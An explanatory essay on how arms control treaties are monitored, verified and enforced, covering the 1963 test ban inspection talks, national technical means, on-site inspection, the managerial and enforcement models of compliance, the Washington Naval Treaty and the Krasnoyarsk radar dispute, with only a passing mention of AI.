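# Arms Control Verification and Compliance: How Treaties Are Monitored and Enforced, and What Carries Over to AI

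## What it means to monitor, verify and comply with an arms treaty

Arms control treaties limit or ban weapons, and governments usually sign them with rivals they do not fully trust. Compliance means keeping the promises in a treaty, and verification means checking whether the other side is keeping them. Since the late 1950s, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) have developed many methods for both, as have most of the world's governments through wider treaties. These methods include spy satellites, exchanged lists of missiles, inspection teams, and standing committees where diplomats argue over what the evidence means.

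In early 1963 the American, British and Soviet governments were trying to ban all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Western side wanted to send inspectors to some of the unexplained tremors each year. Moscow offered three visits a year and Washington asked for seven. In April President Kennedy and Prime Minister Harold Macmillan wrote to Nikita Khrushchev that the difference "should not be impossible to resolve" (State Department, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, 1963). But Khrushchev withdrew his offer at a meeting on 15 July, and the Western envoys replied that they would accept, without inspections, a ban on tests in the atmosphere, outer space and the sea (State Department, *Editorial Note*). The treaty that the three governments signed on 5 August bans tests in those three environments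 but does not cover underground tests.

*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces an earlier American demand for twenty inspections to the idea of sampling a fifth of the unidentified seismic events on Soviet soil. Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) puts the figure at eight to ten by December 1962, and Burr and Montford add that he would have considered six or even five if the two sides could agree on how inspections would run. Khrushchev replied that he thought inspection unnecessary and offered two or three only to get an agreement. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay that recommends the episode to anyone designing limits on AI, calls both the American and Soviet figures political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept. That seems right even for the twenty, which was based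 on a calculation, because seismology cannot determine whether inspecting a fifth of the events is enough or a tenth would do.

The two sides also disagreed about whether to settle the inspection procedures first, as Washington wanted, or the number of inspections, as Moscow wanted. William Foster, the chief American arms control official, told Soviet diplomats in January that a quota would be futile if the procedures could block the visits, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*. One of those diplomats, Semyon Tsarapkin, had mocked the American approach in the late 1950s by comparing it to quarrelling over how to preserve a bearskin while the bear was still in the woods. SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, a study from the mid-1980s, gives the American answer that there is little point in shooting the bear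 if nobody knows how to preserve the skin.

### Monitoring, verification, compliance, enforcement

The test-ban talks involved four activities that people often confuse. Monitoring is gathering information that bears on a treaty obligation, in this case through seismographs and, had there been any, visits. Verification is judging from that information whether the other party complies. Ifft writes in *Witness for the Prosecution* that political leaders make this judgment, though he concedes that in everyday use "verification" covers both monitoring and judging. Compliance is doing what the treaty requires, in this case not setting off bombs. Enforcement is whatever the other parties do to make cheating do the cheater more harm than good.

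Compliance with a treaty also doesn't guarantee that the treaty does any good. The superpowers stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere after the 1963 test ban treaty. Burr and Montford count that as a public health success, but they also note that the treaty made underground testing routine and so contributed to the arms race. A state can also prepare to break a treaty without violating it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not entered into force, forbids nuclear explosions but not preparations for them, and Ifft notes that even clear evidence of preparations would not justify a request for an inspection.

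### From treaty text to response

Verification begins with the wording of the treaty, according to Woolf (2011) in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a guide for the US Congress. Inspectors can look only for what negotiators have defined. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 capped American and Russian deployed strategic warheads at 2,200 each, but it had no agreed definition of the warheads to count, and the cap applied only on 31 December 2012. Woolf observes that neither side could comply with or violate the cap before that date. A total ban is easier to check than a ceiling because any weapon found is a violation. According to UNIDIR and VERTIC's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook on verification, this encouraged the negotiators of the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty to ban a whole class of missiles. Negotiators sometimes choose what to limit based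 on what each side can monitor. The Congressional Research Service (1982) explained that this was partly why the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) ended in 1972 with limits on launchers and not on warheads.

Next the parties declare the numbers, types and locations of their weapons, and in the more elaborate treaties they also notify each other when weapons move. An inspector can then go to a named base and compare what is there with what the host declared, rather than having to search for weapons. Any weapon found elsewhere needs an explanation.

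Monitoring then tests the declaration. Most of the information used to monitor the US-Soviet treaties came from national technical means, a state's own satellites, radars and electronic listening equipment, which work from outside the other country's territory. Governments would run these systems with or without a treaty, but a treaty can make them easier to use. In 1972 Washington and Moscow promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means and not to hide forces from them, though they did not specify what counted as hiding. The SALT II treaty of 1979 also banned withholding telemetry, the data a missile transmits during a flight test, where this would impede verification. But it let the country doing the testing decide which data the other side needed, which Woolf treats as one of the uncertainties that later negotiators had to clear up.

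On-site inspection, a visit by foreign or international inspectors to a place that a treaty covers, happens only where the parties agree to it. Early inspection agreements carried little risk of exposing military secrets. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959, for example, allowed inspections on a continent where it permitted no military installations, so inspectors would see such secrets only if a party was already violating the treaty. Extensive inspection on American and Soviet soil began only with the INF Treaty. Inspectors inevitably see things unrelated to the treaty, which worries hosts a good deal. One remedy is managed access, in which the host may cover unrelated equipment, switch off certain computers, or let inspectors into only randomly chosen areas.

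Assessment begins with analysts, who sort the images and signals and compare sources. Their findings usually leave some points unclear. Political leaders, not inspectors in the field, then decide whether the findings amount to a violation. Under the bilateral treaties, Ifft writes, an inspection team may report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation", which keeps visits calmer and allows for evidence the team did not see.

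A government that doubts another's compliance normally raises its concerns before acting on them. Each of the main US-Soviet treaties set up a consultative commission for this purpose, starting with the Standing Consultative Commission for the SALT I agreements. The commissions meet in secret and can discuss classified material. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, report that most of the business is technical and ends with an explanation or a changed procedure. The commission for the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) produced more than a hundred agreements and joint statements, by Ifft's count. Advocates of the managerial model, who think consultation and assistance secure compliance better than punishment does, base much of their case on such work.

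If talks fail, the complaining state can change its own forces to offset whatever the violator gained or, in the extreme case, leave the treaty.

### Who decides

The bilateral treaties have no authority above the parties. Washington and Moscow each collected their own data and drew their own conclusions, and the commission could broker a settlement but could not rule on who was right. This arrangement suits two powers with large intelligence services but not most other countries. Ifft asks how a country like Bolivia is supposed to judge the technical details of what Iran may be doing.

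The large multilateral treaties therefore rely on international inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons each have a permanent technical staff of international civil servants. A conference of all the members sets broad policy, and a smaller executive body of member states oversees the staff. The staff gather and analyse the evidence, and the member states use it to reach a collective finding through the executive body or the conference. In serious cases, they can take that finding to the United Nations Security Council, which can bind states, whereas Ifft points out that the inspectorates' own decisions are not binding.

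An international inspectorate is also handicapped by having to treat all members alike, so the nuclear agency devotes enormous resources to countries that nobody suspects. It may not have all the evidence either, because governments withhold intelligence to protect how they got it. Ifft therefore argues that such a body may know enough to say that a state is violating a treaty, but should be careful about certifying that a state is not. Even so, he argues that after the 2003 invasion of Iraq turned up no weapons of mass destruction, most of the world would sooner believe a respected international body than any one country.

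### How much verification is enough

No monitoring system detects every violation, so governments have needed a standard for how much detection is enough. In the 1970s American officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they had high confidence of detecting militarily significant violations early enough to respond and offset the danger. The CIA's *SALT II*, a paper from the debate over that treaty, distinguishes this standard from the ability to detect every Soviet departure from the text. Its worst case is a covert deployment of missiles in strategically significant numbers, but it also calls for timely warning of lesser trends that would show Moscow abandoning the limits.

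The Reagan administration thought this too lax. It believed the Soviet Union had shown that it might break provisions even without gaining a military advantage, and that a government that ignored such violations would suffer politically. So it asked for "effective" verification, which meant catching smaller violations as well. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* made the same complaint, arguing that earlier officials had dismissed violations as irrelevant because the advantage from secret cheating looked small, when Soviet violations had often been militarily significant.

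The gap between "adequate" and "effective" verification nearly closed when the administration had its own treaty to defend. In 1988 Paul Nitze, a veteran negotiator testifying for the INF Treaty, told senators he had "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviets could not deploy a "militarily meaningful" force for any length of time without the United States getting some indication of it. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* reports that the president used "effective" to mean detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond, which is the old definition of "adequate". Nitze admitted that some missiles might stay hidden in the Soviet Union's vast territory. According to the press report *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, he argued that a hidden force would decay, and that Soviet commanders would trust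 the missiles less every year without flight tests, which the other side would notice.

Some questions about verification are technical, and specialists can estimate the answers, such as the odds of finding a hidden missile or how long an untested missile stays reliable. But what counts as "significant" and how much risk is tolerable are matters of judgment, and the answers have changed with politics. In 2002 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told the Senate that the Moscow Treaty needed no detailed verification measures because neither side had any interest in evading it, a claim few in Washington would have made about the Soviet Union in 1982.

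In 1961 Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, proposed a more mechanical way to choose how much inspection to require. He argued that inspection should start light and grow as stockpiles shrink, because ten secret warheads matter little against an arsenal of thousands but a great deal against one of fifty. SIPRI's study finds that this reasoning fits the record poorly. Arsenals grew substantially over the next two decades, so by Wiesner's reasoning demands for verification should have eased, but they became stricter. The study suggests that suspicion rises with the number of weapons, whereas Wiesner had assumed it was constant.

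SIPRI also describes a case in which even clean data don't settle whether a country is complying. Suppose a treaty lets a country move a fixed number of missile launchers among a much larger number of shelters, and the country opens some shelters at random for satellite inspection. As an invented example, say there are 1,000 shelters, the limit is 100 launchers, and the country opens 50 shelters. If it is honest, about five launchers should be visible. If it has hidden 20 extra, about six should be. The chance of seeing exactly five is roughly 19 per cent in the first case and 17 per cent in the second, so an observer who sees five learns almost nothing about whether the country is cheating and will probably keep his earlier view. Opening more shelters would help, but it would also show a rival where the missiles are.

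Imperfect verification can still be useful, because a government that cheats cannot be sure that it will escape notice, or for how long. UNIDIR and VERTIC argue that even a modest system therefore deters cheating, unless a government does not care about being caught. Many American critics in the 1970s and 1980s, however, expected Washington to catch the Soviets cheating and then do nothing because it lacked the weapons or the will to respond, a problem that better satellites would not have solved.

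### What the law allows after a breach

Treaty law lets parties suspend or end a treaty in response to a "material breach", but not a minor violation such as a late report or an error in a declaration. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Ifft cites, defines a material breach as repudiating the treaty without a right to do so, or violating a provision essential to its "object or purpose". Under Article 60 of the convention, if one party to a bilateral treaty commits a material breach, the other may end the treaty or suspend all or part of it. In a multilateral treaty, the other parties may do the same by unanimous agreement, and a state specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator.

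Withdrawal is a separate right, and a government does not have to prove a breach to use it. Many arms control treaties let a party leave if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests", and the party alone makes that judgement. The 1963 test ban has such a clause and requires three months' notice.

Governments have both suspended arms treaties and withdrawn from them. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025) lists the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, the American suspension of the INF Treaty and withdrawal from it in 2019 after years of complaints about Russian violations, and Russia's 2023 announcement that it would suspend its participation in New START, the 2010 successor to START. The same agency's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear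 Forces (INF) Treaty* reports that, while Washington was still deciding how to respond on the INF Treaty, analysts warned that suspending or leaving arms control agreements might harm American security because it would also lift the limits on Russia's nuclear forces.

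## The managerial model of compliance and the case for enforcement

Two American lawyers, Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, argued that governments should rarely need to suspend or leave a treaty over a violation, because most departures from treaties are not attempts to cheat. He had been the State Department's legal adviser under Kennedy, and she had been under secretary of the Air Force under Carter. His 1972 article in the *Harvard Law Review*, "An Inquiry into the Workings of Arms Control Agreements", examined how the officials who negotiate and carry out an arms treaty acquire a stake in keeping it. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) extended this thinking to treaties on trade, labour and the environment. Their book *The New Sovereignty* (1995) added that few states can now get what they want alone, so governments value their standing in international organisations and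 will make some effort to protect it.

This is the managerial model. The rival enforcement model holds that demanding treaties last only if cheating leaves the cheater worse off.

### A presumption that states comply

Louis Henkin, a legal scholar, claimed that nations keep "almost all of their obligations almost all of the time". Chayes and Chayes point out that nobody had supplied evidence for this and that it is hard to see how anyone could. In their example, Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia. A compliance rate would have to weigh the two invasions against the three respected borders, and there is no agreed way to do that.

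The opposite claim, which goes back to Machiavelli, is that rulers keep their word only when doing so serves their interests. This is just as hard to test. Scholars who hold it usually count a good reputation and other countries' continued compliance among a state's interests, so almost any act of compliance can look self-interested.

Chayes and Chayes therefore treat both claims as assumptions and ask which is more useful to someone trying to improve compliance. If states follow only military and economic interests, the obvious tool is sanctions, which governments seldom use. If states have a general propensity to comply, attention shifts to the meetings, reports and reviews that secure most compliance in practice. Chayes and Chayes are candid about this choice, but because no compliance record could refute such an assumption, a good record can't give it much support either.

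Their first reason for finding the assumption plausible is efficiency. Reconsidering a treaty takes up officials' time, which is scarce. Once a treaty is in force, government departments turn it into rules and routines, and following them becomes the default. An official who dislikes the treaty will usually argue about what a clause means, because it is hard to persuade others to violate the treaty outright.

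Treaties also tend to suit the states that join them, since no state has to join. An American position on arms control must get past the State and Defense Departments, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the CIA and others before foreign negotiators see it, and then the governments bargain with each other. Some of the negotiators will later have to run the treaty. Chayes and Chayes suspect that if violations become widespread, the original bargain did not reflect the interests of the states living under it. They admit that a state's incentives can change after it signs, and that a powerful state can wreck the result of long negotiations, as the United States did when it rejected the Law of the Sea convention after more than a decade of talks.

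Their last reason is that officials feel obliged to obey the law. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, for example, restricted American and Soviet missile defences. Without the treaty, a new Soviet missile defence would have led to a limited American countermove. The same system built in violation of the treaty would have provoked broad hostility and endangered cooperation for years. As evidence that governments feel this obligation, Chayes and Chayes cite the care governments take over treaty texts, which would make little sense if nobody expected the texts to bind. But a government that cared only about retaliation and reputation would also haggle over the wording, so this evidence does not distinguish a sense of obligation from self-interest.

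In "Why Do Nations Obey International Law?" (1997), Yale law professor Harold Koh argued that international rules become part of a government's own habits through a repeated process. Someone challenges the government's conduct, the two sides argue about what the rule means, and the government gradually builds the resulting interpretation into its own laws and procedures. If it later breaks the rule, it faces opposition from domestic lawyers, legislators and agencies as well as foreign governments.

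The Reagan administration's missile defence programme shows how such habits may restrain one party to a treaty without reassuring the other. Congress insisted that the programme respect the traditional reading of the ABM Treaty, which barred tests of components for a space-based defence. Chayes and Chayes report that the Pentagon set up a special legal unit, which conscientiously checked every planned test against detailed internal rules. But the rules were secret and often relied on power limits or design features that outsiders could not necessarily see. The United States would probably not have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms.

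### Why states fall short

If states generally mean to comply, their apparent violations need another explanation, and Chayes and Chayes offer three: ambiguous treaty language, limited capacity to comply, and the time that change takes. As lawyers, they think of these as defences that can excuse a state's conduct if it acted in good faith.

Treaty language often fails to settle a particular case. Negotiators can't foresee every situation, and they sometimes cover a disagreement with a phrase that each side can read its own way. More detail helps only up to a point. The 1963 test ban runs to two or three pages, while START is the size of a telephone book. But detailed rules create their own loopholes, and few people understand them all. In the early years of SALT I, the United States put opaque shelters over missile silos while it worked on them, despite having promised not to hide forces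 deliberately. SALT II later settled the matter by banning shelters that impeded verification. The United States accused the Soviet Union of many violations of arms treaties, but Chayes and Chayes consider all of them open to argument except one, a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia.

Some governments fail to comply because they lack the means to do what they promised. Any state can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, as the 1963 test ban requires. But START required its parties to destroy weapons, and when the Soviet Union broke up, many of its successor states may have lacked the knowledge or money to do so. Compliance is even harder when it depends on private companies. Iraq bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany for its nuclear weapons programme, although those countries should have been among the best at controlling such exports. The Montreal Protocol,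 a treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, was signed in 1987, but four years later only about half its members had fully reported their consumption of those chemicals. Experts appointed by the members found that most of the others were developing countries that could not do so without technical help.

A count of who complies at any one moment can mislead, because many treaties start a process that takes years. START gave its parties seven years to make their cuts, in three phases. The first ozone convention, in 1985, required governments only to cooperate on research and policy. In 1987 they agreed to halve their consumption of the main ozone-destroying gases by 2000, and in 1990 they agreed to end it by the same date.

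The weakest part of the argument is the claim that deliberate violations are rare. Chayes and Chayes base it mainly on "a passing familiarity with foreign affairs". The closest they come to data is a survey by the political scientist Robert Keohane, who searched two hundred years of American foreign relations and found only forty "theoretically interesting" cases in which the government seriously questioned whether to keep an inconvenient commitment. The survey counts hard choices in one country, so it cannot give a rate of violation. The excuses for noncompliance also apply unevenly to arms control. The superpowers were capable of not building a missile or a radar, so the argument has to explain their disputes mostly by ambiguity.

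### An acceptable level of compliance

Chayes and Chayes do not think a treaty needs perfect compliance. They compare treaty compliance to obeying the speed limit on an American interstate highway, where the average speed is perhaps ten miles an hour above the limit and the police rarely stop anyone within that margin. The police are trying to keep speeding within bounds rather than make every driver obey.

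The acceptable level of compliance depends on how much the parties rely on each other's performance, so one would expect security treaties to be strict. They sometimes are, as in the 1970s, when American pressure ended projects in South Korea and Taiwan to build reprocessing plants, which can extract plutonium for weapons from spent fuel. But the Reagan administration sent Congress long lists of alleged Soviet violations and made no serious move to leave the treaties. Chayes and Chayes infer that the violations threatened neither American security nor the main bargain of the ABM Treaty. The Heritage Foundation, as the previous section noted, took Soviet violations more seriously.

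An economist would say that governments should spend more on enforcement until an extra dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of compliance. Nobody can measure these quantities, so governments settle the acceptable level of compliance through politics, much as they settled the treaty's terms. Chayes and Chayes also think that scholars exaggerate the danger of one violation leading to others. States that benefit from a treaty overall may keep to it even while others cheat. Chayes and Chayes accept that a treaty could still collapse if enough states defected or a major power committed a flagrant violation, and that states may press harder for compliance when they sense that collapse is near.

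The comparison with speeding works best when small violations do little harm. Jerome Wiesner's reasoning about stockpiles implies that tolerance for violations has to shrink as a treaty requires deeper cuts.

### Remedies and the objections to sanctions

The managerial model's remedies match the supposed causes of noncompliance. Better ways to settle disputes address ambiguity, and technical and financial help addresses limited capacity. Transparency, meaning open information about what each party is doing, should bring national policies into line over time.

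Chayes and Chayes combine these remedies in a process they call "jawboning", sustained pressure on a government to explain itself. If a state says that a clause is unclear, the other parties can agree on what it means. If the state then says that it lacks money or expertise, they can supply some. If it asks for time, they can set a schedule. Most cases should be resolved at one of these steps. A state that is deliberately violating the treaty will eventually run out of excuses, and it must then either comply or openly defy a rule it accepted, which is uncomfortable even for a powerful country.

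Sanctions, by contrast, are expensive and hard to organise, and their effect is doubtful. Only major powers can impose them alone, and sanctions work best against weak countries, which makes them look unfair. A country usually retaliates under a treaty by ceasing to comply itself, but in a treaty with many members this also hurts those who kept their promises. It may also set off further retaliation that does more damage than the original violation. Chayes and Chayes would reserve coercion for flagrant cases.

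Some of Chayes and Chayes's own examples involve threats, however. Japan joined a temporary halt to whaling after the United States threatened trade sanctions. It also accepted a ban on ivory imports after the United States hinted at trade sanctions and the other members of the wildlife treaty threatened not to hold their next conference in Kyoto. Chayes and Chayes describe these pressures openly, but the cases don't show that persuasion alone would have been enough.

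### The selection argument

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accept that states generally comply with treaties and that enforcement has played little part in this, but they dispute what it implies.

They imagine a school board member who supported cuts to music funding and wants to know whether the cuts did any harm. She goes to fifteen concerts in her district and fifteen in a district that didn't cut music funding, and she counts the mistakes. Both orchestras make few, even though hers now rehearses 75 per cent less. She concludes that rehearsals don't improve an orchestra. But her orchestra may have switched to easier music, playing Haydn where it would once have tried Mahler, and she can't detect that by counting mistakes.

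Governments choose which treaties to join, and they seldom spend years negotiating an agreement that they expect the parties to break. A high rate of compliance could therefore mean either that states will keep any treaty they sign, even without enforcement, or that they sign only treaties that need little enforcement. Counting violations can't show which explanation is right. If the second is right, past compliance is poor evidence of whether states would keep a more demanding treaty.

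To separate them, we have to account for how demanding the treaty is. Downs and colleagues call this the depth of cooperation, and measure it by how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A treaty that caps missiles at the number each side already planned to build has almost no depth, however many missiles it covers. Nobody can observe what states would have done, so Downs and colleagues suggest estimating it from either the situation when the treaty was signed or a projection of the earlier trend, though they admit that both estimates are crude.

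### How much punishment a treaty needs

The reply draws on the theory of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In any single period, each state does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both keep the treaty than if both cheat. A state may still keep the treaty if it expects the other to respond to cheating by ceasing to comply for a while.

Say that cheating brings a one-time gain G, and that the punishment costs the cheater L in each of the n periods that follow. Governments usually care less about the future than the present, and the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much weight a loss keeps when it moves one period further away. Punishment deters cheating if

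G ≤ L(δ + δ² + … + δⁿ).

As an invented example, let δ be 0.95 and L be 4. In present value, the cheater loses 3.80 in the first period of punishment, 3.61 in the second and 3.43 in the third. The total is 7.41 after two periods and 10.84 after three, so it takes three periods to deter a gain of 10. Permanent punishment adds up to 4 × 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 76, so no length of punishment would deter a gain of 80. The parties would then need a harsher penalty or a less ambitious treaty.

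The result depends heavily on how much a government cares about the future. With a discount factor of 0.96, endless punishment amounts to a loss of 96, which would deter a violation worth 80. The loss is only 16 if the discount factor is 0.80, perhaps because the leader expects to lose office or go to war.

Deterrence also depends on monitoring. If the other side has only an even chance of noticing the violation, the expected loss falls by half, and deterring the gain of 10 takes six periods of punishment instead of three. Better monitoring can therefore make a mild penalty sufficient, but monitoring deters nobody if no penalty follows.

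Downs and colleagues apply the same reasoning to tariffs. In their model, two countries would each charge a 100 per cent tariff without a treaty, and a treaty cuts both tariffs equally. Deeper cuts make both countries better off, but the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. With a discount factor of 0.95, two periods of punishment can support a cut of 5 per cent, but even endless punishment can't support a cut of more than 37.19 per cent. These figures come from assumed preferences, not estimates for real countries. Beyond this example, deeper agreements need stronger punishment, provided that the temptation to cheat grows with depth.

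The punishment must outweigh what the cheater gained, but it need not match the violation in kind or equal the harm to the victim. A single state can impose it by withholding cooperation on something else, so no world authority is required. Downs and colleagues concede that their argument "fizzles" if few important treaties resemble a prisoner's dilemma. Some treaties are more like agreeing on which side of the road to drive on, where nobody gains by breaking the rule once others follow it. Because nobody can observe a government's preferences directly, the authors look at what treaties required and why states broke them.

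### The record in arms control

The SALT agreements of the 1970s fit the selection argument well. The 1972 interim agreement froze the number of launchers for intercontinental missiles. The United States had none under construction, and the Soviet Union could finish those it was building. Both could add submarine-launched missiles and improve the weapons they had. SALT II would have required real reductions in launchers and bombers, but it allowed the number of intercontinental missiles with multiple warheads to rise by 40 per cent from its signing in 1979 to 1985. Downs and colleagues find that the total number of nuclear weapons, including the cruise missiles allowed on bombers, could grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Good compliance with limits like these is weak evidence of whether the same governments would have accepted painful ones.

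The treaties from the end of the Cold War are harder for the enforcement side to explain. The INF Treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles, and the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) sharply reduced tanks, aircraft and other conventional weapons in Europe. START cut the missiles and bombers it covered by about 30 per cent and warheads by 40 per cent. None of these treaties prescribed penalties for violations. Downs and colleagues admit they are inclined to count them as deep agreements that needed little enforcement. But they doubt the treaties were as deep as they look, because the baseline for judging their depth is the arms production of a Soviet system that no longer existed. They say nobody would measure NATO's depth by comparing Germany's behaviour during the Second World War with its behaviour afterwards.

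That answer fits START better than it fits the INF Treaty. The two countries signed START less than five months before the Soviet Union dissolved. When Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in December 1987, the Soviet state and its alliance were intact, though Gorbachev had already begun to change Soviet policy. The answer also comes close to making the theory impossible to refute. If every deep treaty that survives without punishment is taken as proof that its parties' interests had changed, no treaty could count against the theory.

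Downs and colleagues accept that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have done more to produce cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. They object that governments don't know how to bring about such changes when they need them, but do know something about imposing penalties.

Downs and colleagues' strongest case of deliberate cheating is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size and number of the main powers' largest warships. They say that arms control scholars regard it as the most ambitious arms agreement of its kind and the one with the most compliance problems. A signatory could convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but the American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* came closer to 36,000. Japan's cruiser *Atago* and Italy's *Gorizia* each exceeded their announced size by 20 per cent. Downs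 and colleagues also cite Japan's giant battleship *Yamato*, but Japan began building it in 1937, after the treaty had lapsed, so it is not evidence of a breach.

Ambiguity explains some of this record. The treaty restricted bases and fortifications in the Pacific without defining either term, which left room to argue about what Japan was building on the islands it governed there. But unclear definitions can't explain why a navy would announce one size for a ship and build another, and these countries were capable of building smaller ships. A managerialist might treat an American carrier that was 9 per cent overweight like a car slightly over the speed limit. That comparison is harder to make for Japan, which broke the rules "seriously, systematically, and often clandestinely", according to a study by Robert Kaufman that Downs and colleagues cite.

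Kaufman found that the United States missed most of the Japanese violations, so better monitoring would have helped. He also found that domestic politics discouraged Washington from responding to those it knew about or suspected. The strategist Fred Iklé had raised this problem in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?", arguing that a government tempted to cheat will care less about being detected than about how others will respond. Downs and colleagues draw on him to argue that transparency matters mainly because of the reaction it provokes. Managerial writers believe that a high chance of discovery can deter cheating by itself, because it reduces what the cheater can expect to gain. That may be true when cheating works only if it stays secret, but a country that benefits from an extra cruiser even if its rival knows about it has less to fear from discovery.

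### Where management and enforcement meet

Managerial and enforcement scholars both cite the effort to stop tankers from discharging oil at sea. From 1954, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge on a voyage, but nobody could easily check what captains did far from land. Tightening the limits achieved little. In 1978 governments began to require separate tanks for ballast water to keep it from mixing with oil. The tanks were costly for owners, but shipping authorities could see whether a ship had them. Chayes and Chayes report nearly 100 per cent compliance.

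Proponents of the managerial model credit the new tanker rule, which was much easier to monitor. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also turn away or detain a tanker that lacked the required certificate, and that a single day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, far more than the usual fine. Both explanations seem right. Ports needed a rule they could check to know which ships to detain, and owners would have had less reason to pay for the tanks if ships without them faced no consequences.

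World trade agreements became more demanding in the 1990s, so they offer a test of whether enforcement strengthens as commitments deepen. Under the earlier General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, an accused country could block a ruling against it, and the members authorised retaliation only once. Under the World Trade Organization, which began work in 1995, if the offender neither stops nor pays compensation, retaliation is approved unless all the members vote against it. Downs and colleagues doubt that governments would have accepted the deeper commitments without this protection against cheating. The deeper commitments and the stronger enforcement came out of the same negotiations, which fits their theory but does not prove that the commitments depended on the enforcement.

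### Later research on selection and compliance

Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to measure how much treaties change what states do. In *Treaty Compliance and Violation* (2010), a review of this work, Simmons writes that almost all such studies face the problem that states choose which treaties to write and ratify. Statistical methods can address this problem, but she calls them "highly imperfect".

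Jana von Stein addressed this problem in "Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?" (2005). She studied an International Monetary Fund rule under which members that accept it promise not to restrict payments for trade. Simmons had found in an earlier study that countries that accepted the rule imposed fewer restrictions. Von Stein used a statistical model that allowed for unobserved reasons why a country might accept the rule, and found that the promise itself had little effect. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year. They compared countries that accepted the rule with otherwise similar countries that did not, and still found an effect. They also argued that a treaty can both attract states inclined to comply and make them comply more.

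Studies of security treaties suggest that changed interests often lead to violations. Simmons reports that Ashley Leeds and Burcu Savun found that about 34 per cent of alliances over two centuries ended in opportunistic violation. Violation was more than twice as likely after a significant change in a member's power or political institutions, or after a member made a new outside alliance. Benjamin Valentino and colleagues studied 148 international conflicts since 1900 and found no sign that states that had ratified treaties on the laws of war intentionally killed fewer civilians. The military strategy a state chose did make a clear difference. Simmons cautions that the treaties might have influenced the choice of strategy, an effect the study would miss.

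James Morrow studied eight areas of the laws of war, including the treatment of prisoners and the use of chemical weapons. He found that ratifying a treaty did not by itself improve a state's conduct. But when both sides had ratified it, each was more likely to respond to the other's violations in kind, and this reciprocity was associated with better compliance. Morrow argues that a treaty makes clear what counts as a violation and so allows a more precise response. If he is right, the managerial remedy of reducing ambiguity also makes enforcement more effective.

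Legal obligation seems to matter by itself in some countries. Between 2002 and 2006 the United States pressed other governments to promise not to surrender Americans to the International Criminal Court, and threatened to cut off military aid to some that refused. Members of the court that signed would have broken their obligation to cooperate with it. Judith Kelley found that members with a strong commitment to the rule of law tended to refuse. In her four case studies, Costa Rica, Estonia and Australia refused and cited their earlier legal obligations, while Botswana gave in. This supports the managerial view that norms can outweigh material pressure. However, states chose whether to join the court, and Simmons notes that democracies and states with good human rights records were more likely to ratify, so selection may explain some of the result.

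Virginia Page Fortna's research on peace agreements comes closest to testing management and enforcement together. She found that peace lasted longer under agreements with demilitarised zones, joint commissions to monitor them and guarantees from outside powers. The commissions give former enemies a place to raise problems, and the guarantees give each side more to lose by returning to fighting. But Simmons points out that governments that badly want peace may be the ones that write strong agreements, so their wish for peace could explain why it lasts, rather than the agreement's design.

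## The Krasnoyarsk radar: treating a violation as a dispute to settle

The United States and the Soviet Union also had a joint commission, whose best-known case concerned a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. Soviet officials defended the radar or tried to bargain over it for six years before admitting that it violated the 1972 ABM Treaty and agreeing to take it down. Managerial writers can point to the treaty's survival and the use of talks to end the violation, while enforcement writers can point to the years of denial and the pressure from Washington.

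Chayes and Chayes worked on arms control disputes before they wrote about treaties in general. The title of their article "From Law Enforcement to Dispute Settlement" (*International Security*, spring 1990) contrasts two ways of handling a suspected violation. A government can treat it as a matter of law enforcement, gathering evidence, announcing a verdict and looking for a punishment, or it can ask the other side to explain itself and then try to agree with it on what happened and what the treaty requires.

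Their 1993 article cites the earlier one on verification standards and on Soviet radars, and its reasoning explains why policing is a poor model for arms treaties. The police can take a suspect to court, but governments can go to an international tribunal only if both consent, so a charge by one government against another usually never gets a ruling. Without one, Chayes and Chayes argue, discussion between the parties becomes an important way of working out what a rule means.

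They also doubted that the United States needed as much verification as it demanded. Washington had insisted for years on extensive on-site inspection, but drew back in 1987 when Moscow accepted inspection with almost no limits. This suggests the earlier demand was a poor guide to what American security required.

In 1991 the two lawyers extended the argument to treaties on other subjects in "Compliance Without Enforcement", and two years later they set out the general theory. The theory still treated a violation as a dispute, and its three excuses for noncompliance are the answers an accused state might give.

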